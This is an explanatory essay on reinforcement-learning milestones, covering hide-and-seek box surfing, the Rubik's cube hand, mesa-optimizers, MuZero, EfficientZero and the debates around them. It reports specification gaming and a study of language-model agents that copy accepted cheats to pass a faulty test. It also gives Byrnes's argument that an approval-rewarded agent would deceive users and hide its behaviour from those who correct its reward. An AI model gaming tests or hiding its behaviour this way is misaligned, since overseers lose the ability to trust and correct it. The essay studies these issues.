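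Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained the agents by self-play, with the same software that OpenAI had used for OpenAI Five. An autocurriculum is a sequence of ever harder problems that competing agents create for each other. This one had six stages:

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
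| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride a box to the shelter ("box surfing") |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock the boxes and ramps before the seekers can move |

After the fourth stage, the researchers suspected that the agents would develop no new strategies, and for 270 million games none appeared. Then the seekers learned box surfing, which relied on a quirk in the simulation. An agent could move itself whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it moved the box too. The seekers brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter.

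The agents found other flaws too. Some hiders forced ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Some seekers discovered that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it for the rest of the game.

Scale mattered here as it had in Dota 2. When OpenAI trained on smaller batches of experience, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the number of games allowed. OpenAI also tried to get agents to learn without specific instructions by rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved objects around with no apparent direction, whereas the competing agents behaved in ways people could recognise.

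### Five tests of transfer

OpenAI hoped that agents would learn general skills from hide-and-seek that they could use elsewhere. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world: counting objects, locking a box and returning to the start, locking several boxes in order, moving boxes to marked places, and building a shelter around a cylinder. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch or had first been trained with a reward for reaching rare situations.

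The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents that had never played on the two locking tasks and on moving boxes to marked places. They were slightly worse at counting and learned to build the shelter a little more slowly, although shelters had been their first invention. OpenAI suggested that the skills were too entangled with the original game to adapt easily. Rohin Shah suggested that because each new strategy beat everything before it, an agent needed only the latest one and could forget the rest.

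Outside researchers disagreed about the value of the result. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it after Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether the goal of such work is to imitate evolution, which fits an animal to one niche, or the ability of people and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Judging by the five tests, hide-and-seek is much closer to imitating evolution.

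### Boxes and ramps as instrumental goals

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the game in his 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He cited it as an early case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. What happens to the boxes and ramps greatly affects the reward, so controlling them is an instrumental goal for both teams, even though OpenAI never rewarded control.

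Hiders and seekers have opposite objectives, but both learned to control the same objects, which fits Carlsmith's point particularly well. In one variant, the hiders also learned to trap the seekers.

The game is much weaker evidence for the general claim that capable AI systems will seek power. Agents can change almost nothing in the arena except objects, so once both teams could run well, nearly any improvement had to involve boxes or ramps. The agents also played hundreds of millions of games, enough to learn each habit separately. A hider may lock a ramp simply because doing so led to reward in the past, without its network representing control as useful for other purposes.

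The transfer results favour that modest interpretation. Agents with a general grasp of why controlling objects is useful should have had a clear advantage in tasks about locking and building, but these agents had little or none. A more direct test, which none of the five tasks included, would put the trained agents in a game where boxes are useless and see whether they still collect them.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan with a model of the world and understand what power would gain them, so it doesn't depend on the game. OpenAI's agents had no built-in planning procedure, and nobody has shown that they learned one. Their behaviour shows that rewarding agents for one thing can lead them to control another. That is a premise of his argument, but much more is needed to reach its conclusion.

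### Was box surfing a cheat?

The seekers were rewarded for seeing the hiders, and when they surfed on boxes they really did see them. Box surfing still looks like specification gaming because the designers never intended it, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes it among its examples.

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. Some of their examples are agents that exploit simulator bugs, such as a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designers had made a wrong assumption about the physics, and the agent exploited it. Box surfing fits this description, since OpenAI had not expected an agent to move the box it was standing on.

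In her public list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Victoria Krakovna restricts the term to behaviour that is clearly a hack, excluding solutions that are merely poor. Whether surfing is a hack depends on what OpenAI wanted. Krakovna and colleagues write that a loophole is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the agent has found a new way to reach its objective, but a problem for a designer who cares about the outcome. They place solutions on a spectrum, from a robot that flipped a Lego block it was meant to stack to AlphaGo's move 37, and admit that they have no objective way to separate the hacks from the good solutions.

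OpenAI's team seems to have held both views. Bowen Baker called the surfing exciting, while the paper lists it among unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. The team penalised hiders for running off with boxes but left surfing in the game. Surfing was specification gaming if the aim was to learn tactics that would work in a real room, but it was a success if the aim was to see what competition would produce.

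For safety, the label matters less than the designers' wrong assumption that made the behaviour possible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic-management AI whose designers never considered that the routing software might have security holes. A capable enough system could find and use them. Designers of more complex tasks will make more such assumptions without noticing.

### Vaid's study of cheating in groups

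Nobody had told the seekers not to ride on boxes, but the language-model agents in Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) were told not to write code just to get past a test. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave them programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

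Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions, which showed whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated.

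Vaid also arranged 256 agents in networks and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

In both experiments, agents exploited a flaw in their environment, and their behaviour depended on the other agents around them. But in hide-and-seek, training changed the agents' weights over hundreds of millions of games, and opponents had a reason to block each exploit. The hiders eventually stopped the surfing by locking the boxes. Vaid's agents had fixed weights and copied teammates who had no reason to stop them. Their behaviour is better evidence about deliberate rule-breaking, because their instructions included the rule and they often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for ignoring it.

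The effect also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes, and in the networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't measure how often such cheating would start in ordinary use.

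### Training a hand in simulation

A seeker can keep exploiting a flaw in its simulator because it never plays anywhere else, but a robot that learns to rely on such a flaw fails when it handles real objects. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulation's physics and appearance so that what a network learns there also works in reality. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) measured its effect on the network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without randomization, the network was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real images.

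Somebody has to choose how widely to vary each property. Too little variation leaves the network unprepared for reality, and too much makes the task impossible to learn. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization lets the network's performance set the ranges. For the size of the cube it works like this:

1. Training begins with one size, about 5.7 centimetres, so the smallest and largest allowed values are equal.
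2. From time to time the program sets the cube to the largest allowed size, picks the other properties at random from their own ranges, and records how many moves the hand completes.
3. After enough of these tests it averages the results. If the average is above a fixed threshold, the largest allowed size goes up a little. If it is below a second, lower threshold, the size comes back down.
4. The program treats the smallest size the same way in the opposite direction, and does the same for gravity, friction, the cube's weight and the other properties.
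5. Meanwhile the network trains on cubes drawn from the whole current range, so the task becomes harder as the hand improves.

By the end the cube could measure anything from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity could be between about 60% and 140% of its normal strength. Akkaya and colleagues summarise the variety with one number, the average over all *d* properties of the logarithm of each range's width:

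*H* = (1/*d*) Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

The entropy of the simulation's randomisation ranges, which is the average natural logarithm of their widths, was at most −0.569 for the ranges the team set by hand and 0.479 for the automatic ranges used to train the best policy. The difference is at least 1.048, so the automatic ranges were typically at least *e*^1.048, or about 2.9, times as wide.

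The training took several months and the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. It rewarded the hand for bringing the cube closer to the requested position, gave 5 points for reaching it, and took away 20 for dropping the cube. The team then tried each policy ten times on the real hand. A full scramble needed 43 steps, 26 to turn a face and 17 to flip the cube so that another face was on top. Half a scramble needed 22 steps.

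| Policy | How it tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

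With ten attempts, 20% means two successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The rates look low partly because there are so many steps. If every step were equally risky, a hand that succeeded at each one 96% of the time would finish all 43 in about one attempt out of six. Most real scrambles are easier than this one, because almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns.

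### The dispute about "solving"

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) opens by announcing a pair of neural networks trained "to solve the Rubik's Cube". A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the moves, while one network carried them out and the other tracked the cube. Critics, most prominently the psychologist Gary Marcus, called the wording misleading. According to *Cube Controversy*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, they pointed out that the algorithm was more than ten years old and involved no learning, and that the cube contained sensors.

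OpenAI's announcement does name the algorithm. In a footnote, the team explains that it concentrated on what machines still found difficult, perception and handling objects, and so left the choice of moves to existing software. That was sensible, since computers could already find the moves easily. The critics were still right that the headline encourages readers to credit the network with the reasoning. Their objection about sensors is stronger, because the hand never completed a full scramble without them.

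The demonstrations of robustness were striking but informal. The hand kept turning and flipping the cube when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when researchers poked the cube with a toy giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded under these conditions.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, explained that progress was much faster in fields with plenty of data. Most work on robot dexterity now relies heavily on human demonstrations. In 2024, for example, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took laundry from a dryer and folded it. The robot had been trained on about 10,000 hours of recorded robot activity, much of it with people steering the arms.

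### A network that learns with its weights fixed

Meta-learning means training a network to adapt to new situations without further changes to its weights. The hand's network had a memory, a set of internal values that changed as it handled the cube. If it used this memory to work out the properties of each cube, it should improve during a trial and get worse if researchers erased the memory.

Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip was the slowest, and the average time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. They timed only trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement could not come from difficult cubes dropping out. When they erased the memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips, the next flip took noticeably longer, and then the times fell again. The delay was smaller than at the start of the trial, probably because the cube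 was already sitting well in the hand.

Changing the simulated physics while leaving the memory intact caused more failures than erasing the memory, possibly because the hand was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through, failures jumped and then declined, though the hand never did quite as well as one that had started with the broken joint.

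They also trained a small second network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the start of a trial but rose above 80% within seconds. Its accuracy for the cube's weight stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because weight matters less when the hand turns a cube slowly.

OpenAI had hoped for this result. Its researchers reasoned that a network of limited size cannot memorise a solution for each of endlessly many simulations, so it has to learn a procedure for identifying the simulation it is in. In "Risks from Learned Optimization", published four months earlier, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors used a similar argument to predict mesa-optimizers. They argued that varied tasks and limited capacity favour networks that search for a solution over networks that store one.

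The hand is evidence that training can produce a learning procedure inside a network, but not that the network has an objective of its own. During a trial, only the network's information about the cube changes, an adjustment engineers call system identification. The goal comes from outside, because Kociemba's algorithm supplies each move as an input. A mesa-optimizer would also compare possible actions by some standard of its own, and none of these experiments tested for this. Learned reactions that depend on an estimate of the cube's size would produce the same results.

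If the hand had a separate objective, it might, for instance, skilfully and repeatedly turn the cube to a position that nobody had requested. Instead, the team saw that when the hand turned the wrong face by accident, it usually turned that face back and then made the move it had been given.

Safety researchers argued about the same issue in 2020, over a DeepMind network that also adapted with its weights fixed. Some thought it made mesa-optimizers more likely. Sceptics answered that any policy with a memory acts on what it has observed, and that a network with no internal search is almost no evidence about mesa-optimizers. The sceptics were right about objectives, but adaptation makes testing harder even when a network has no objectives of its own. A network that changes its behaviour in use may pass every test and still act badly after seeing something the testers didn't show it. Vaid's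 agents also had fixed weights, and testing one agent alone would have given a cheating rate of 7%.

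## MuZero: planning without being told the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, planned by tree search, exploring branching sequences of possible moves and their outcomes. DeepMind's earlier board-game programs also used tree search, but programmers had to give them the rules. MuZero learned its own substitute for the rules and used that to search. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, the hide-and-seek agents and the network that moved the robot hand all chose their actions without tree search.

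### What MuZero replaced

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game and its result. MuZero does all of this with a learned model, a network that predicts what will follow from MuZero's actions.

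Chess programs don't need a learned model, but robots and industrial machinery rarely come with an exact simulator. For such problems, researchers had model-free methods, which learn what to do in each situation without predicting what happens next, and model-based methods, which learn to predict and then plan. A forum answer to the question *What's the difference between newer Atari-playing AI and the older Deepmind one* compares model-free learning to riding a bicycle, which people learn by falling off, and model-based learning to programming, where you picture how the computer will run your code. In 2019 model-free methods held the records on Atari games. Many model-based methods tried to predict every pixel of the next screen, including details that didn't affect the score.

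MuZero predicts only what its search needs. Its network has three parts:

- The representation function, *h*, turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function, *g*, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, *f*, takes a hidden state and estimates its value (how much reward will follow) and a policy (how promising each action is).

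To train them, the program picks a moment from a recorded game, applies *h* to it, and runs *g* forward for *K* = 5 steps using the actions that the player actually took. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce this loss:

*loss* = Σ [ *l*ʳ(*u*, *r*) + *l*ᵛ(*z*, *v*) + *l*ᵖ(*π*, *p*) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The sum runs over the starting moment and the five steps after it. At each one, the three terms compare the predicted reward *r* with the actual reward *u*, the predicted value *v* with a target *z*, and the predicted policy *p* with the policy *π* produced by the search. The last term keeps the weights *θ* small. In board games, *z* is the final result, and the reward term is omitted. In Atari games, *z* is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of all later rewards.

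No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the real board or screen, so the state can take any form that makes the three predictions accurate. The program improves through the policy term. A search usually finds better moves than the network's initial choices, so training the network to predict the search's results gives the next search a better starting point.

### One move of Go

1. The representation function turns the last eight board positions into a hidden state, the root of the tree.
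2. From the root, the program follows the highest-scoring action at each state until it reaches one it has not tried.
3. The dynamics function computes the hidden state after that action, and the prediction function estimates its value and suggests replies.
4. The program adds the new value to a running average for every action on the path.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 800 simulations, then picks a move, favouring those it tried most often.

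The score in step 2 is roughly

*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

where *Q* is the action's average value so far and *P* is the probability the policy gave it at first. Suppose the program has tried one move 90 times, with *Q* = 0.60 and *P* = 0.6, and another 10 times, with *Q* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.3. Their scores are about 0.68 and 0.89, so the program tries the second move next, although it looks slightly worse. As the visits add up, the bonus shrinks and the average value decides.

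MuZero still uses some information about the rules. At the root of its search tree, it considers only moves that are legal in the real game. Deeper in the tree it has no such limit, so it can explore illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. For chess, DeepMind also extended the input from eight past positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. That change relies on a small piece of the human knowledge that Sutton wanted researchers to leave out.

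### Scores and computing power

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. For each board game DeepMind used 1,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs, to play games and 16 to train the network. Each Atari game needed 40 TPUs for 12 hours.

Researchers score Atari programs on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In Breakout, random play earns about 2 points, the human tester 30, and MuZero 864, so MuZero scores about 3,000%. The table gives results across all 57 games in the standard set.

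| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2 (model-free, previous best) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze searches old games again with the latest network, so it learns more from each frame. It still trained on 200 million frames, which is over a month of continuous play. The standard version used 20 billion, which is more than ten years.

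MuZero scored below the human tester on six games. One was Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero and the tester scored 4,753. A player in that game has to get through a long sequence of jumps before earning any points, so a model that learns from rewards has little to learn from.

### Does MuZero plan only five steps ahead?

One forum critic argued that MuZero was a step towards model-free learning rather than an advance for model-based learning. A model that predicts observations can be reused for a new goal in the same world, but MuZero's model may have discarded whatever didn't affect the original score. A model usually lets a program learn from less data, but on Atari MuZero used about as much as model-free programs. The critic also said that MuZero plans only five steps ahead, compared with one for a model-free program.

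The statement about five steps is wrong, because five is the number of steps the model runs forward in training, and the search can go deeper. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained smaller versions of MuZero and found an average search depth of about 15 steps both in 9×9 Go, with 400 simulations, and in the Atari game Pong, with only 50. The value estimates also account for what happens after the search ends, because the network learns them from the results of whole games.

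In Go, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report that MuZero's strength rose by more than 1,000 Elo points, about the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional, when they raised its search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. AlphaZero, which searches using the true rules, improved almost identically.

MuZero did not depend heavily on search when playing Atari games. Its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and it played well even when it followed its policy without searching. Search still mattered during training. When DeepMind replaced it with a standard model-free method in Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

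*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the learned model directly on two simple control tasks and Breakout. Its reward predictions got worse the further ahead they went, and were worst for action sequences that MuZero itself would rarely choose. When the researchers let the search try any action without the policy's guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments. They speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, which is close to the critic's view.

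Predicting observations doesn't guarantee good planning either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses something that affects reward. The critic was right that MuZero gave up flexibility and some data efficiency for high scores on one goal at a time.

### Reading the plan

A search tree can help people audit a program because it records every line of play the program searched and how it rated each one. MuZero's tree is harder to audit than AlphaZero's because each point in it is an array of numbers rather than a real position that a person can set up on a board.

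Within weeks, Nicholas, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, raised a safety concern about MuZero. He was generally optimistic about model-based methods because programmers usually know which states such a system's plan passes through and ends in. With MuZero they don't, and he hoped later work would examine what its model learns and how to check it for especially bad errors. In the same issue, Rohin Shah argued that the method learns so well because it is easier to learn how a game works than how to play it, and because a search can compare many possible futures, whereas a model-free program learns only from the one that happened.

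Part of MuZero's plan is still readable. The actions in the tree are real actions, with predicted rewards and values, so in Go an auditor can replay them on a board. A robot's planned movements would be harder to check, because without a simulator nobody can work out what situation the model predicts they will produce. MuZero's plans are therefore hardest to check in the settings DeepMind built it for.

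Researchers have since examined the hidden states of such models. Joery de Vries and colleagues plotted them for a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and reported that the network placed situations of similar value close together (*Visualizing MuZero Models*, 2021). Guei and colleagues trained a decoder, a second network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures were accurate for the first few steps and then blurred. In the Atari games they were worse, and in Breakout the decoder could not recover the ball even from the current state.

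One Gomoku search tree continued past Black's victory until White also had five in a row. The picture was blurred, but the network still correctly rated the game as a win for Black. Guei and colleagues found that errors in the value estimates partly cancel when the search averages them, which helps explain how MuZero plays well with a faulty model. The Gomoku example is awkward for an auditor because it shows that the picture can be wrong while the judgement is right, and presumably the reverse can happen too.

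Adding the decoder had little effect on playing strength, so it may be possible to make a planner easier to inspect without making it much weaker. But the researchers trained the decoder together with MuZero, which encourages hidden states that are easy to decode, and their networks were small. The results of He and colleagues also suggest that the model's predictions are most likely to be wrong for unusual actions, which are often the ones an auditor would want to ask about.

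### EfficientZero learns from two hours of play

In late 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from very little data. It averaged about 190% of the human tester's score on 26 Atari games after 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. The 26 games leave out some of the hardest to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

The most important change gave the dynamics function more to learn from. After predicting the next hidden state, EfficientZero applies the representation function to the real next screen and trains the prediction to match the result. This comparison gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, while MuZero's model had only a few. The improvement supports the forum critic's suspicion that a model needs to predict more of the world to learn from less data.

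Some safety researchers saw this as a sign that general AI might come sooner, because deep learning's need for enormous amounts of practice had been a standard argument that it was missing something. The forum user who compared programming with cycling said that if a similar method saved as much data in StarCraft or Minecraft within 18 months, that would be further evidence against forecasts that general AI was far off.

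### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI could become dangerous through abrupt leaps. Paul Christiano expects faster but mostly continuous progress, because many well-funded groups will already be working on anything valuable. In November 2021 the two argued about whether EfficientZero was evidence against Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI", in the part of the field he considered closest to general intelligence.

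They first had to work out how large the improvement was. The paper reported scores 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky said this meant little and asked how much more data the older method would need to catch up. He had at first compared EfficientZero with a version of MuZero that was trained on 200 million frames and scored higher than EfficientZero. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero Reanalyze would need about four times as much data as EfficientZero to match its scores. The estimate assumes that scores rise in proportion to data, and Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher.

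Christiano replied that a fourfold gain was not far from the trend. He guessed that MuZero had doubled efficiency over the year before it, and that the previous year had brought another factor of four. The record for learning from little data belonged to SPR, a small academic group's method that predicted future hidden states but did no tree search. MuZero had never held that record. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano thought researchers in the area would have expected the combination to work. He suggested that they had not tried it because MuZero's search was hard to implement and quick learning on Atari had almost no economic value.

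Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, found the central idea so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it. Richard Ngo asked whether this counted against Christiano too, since if DeepMind believed that efficient learning was on the path to general AI and still neglected it, then important work can go undone. Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours was not a very interesting benchmark, and that DeepMind quite possibly agreed. He had said earlier that a serious but failed attempt by DeepMind would count somewhat against his view, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress. DeepMind was working on something similar. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), which appeared within days of EfficientZero, describes a version of MuZero that is also trained to predict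 what it will observe. Two groups making related improvements at about the same time fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's stronger reply was that if jumps can happen wherever few people are working, the last step before dangerous AI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected the work that leads to transformative AI to attract far more investment than language models had in 2021, and said he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for robotics. Yudkowsky complained that this made the view hard to test, since Christiano could dismiss any present-day jump as unimportant. Christiano offered to bet on language models, vision, translation or robotics instead.

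Five years later, Christiano looks right about EfficientZero. The strongest systems of 2026 grew out of language models, not Atari research, and language models had become one of the most heavily funded technologies in the world. Ankesh Anand, who worked on the DeepMind paper, came close to predicting this in a forum comment. He expected to see more methods that start from general pre-trained models and need only a little task-specific reinforcement learning. This does not settle whether progress in a crowded field will stay gradual.

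### Silver, Sutton and the choice of reward

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero and co-wrote the MuZero paper, returned to learning from experience in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an April 2025 essay written with Sutton. They argue that human data will not take AI much beyond human ability, and that future agents will learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which would make the agents' reasoning hard to read, as MuZero's plans were.

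A proof checker gives an exact reward, but most of what people want has no such test. Silver and Sutton propose using measurements from the world, such as heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. A network would combine these into a reward, which users' feedback would adjust. They argue that people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the planet's resources.

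Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied that month that the plan has an unsolved technical alignment problem. He agrees that powerful future AI may have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But he objects that an agent rewarded for a user's approval learns to obtain approval, by deceiving the user if that works better than helping. Correcting the reward later does not reliably fix this, because an agent that can plan has a reason to hide its behaviour from anyone who might change the reward. Silver and Sutton's proposal works best while the agent is too weak to do this, but their essay is about agents that become superhuman.

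Silver's later research has focused on how agents learn. In October 2025 he, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind published a learning rule that a computer had discovered by comparing the experience of many agents. The rule outperformed all earlier methods, including MuZero, on the Atari games. It determines how an agent changes in response to reward, but people still have to decide what to reward.
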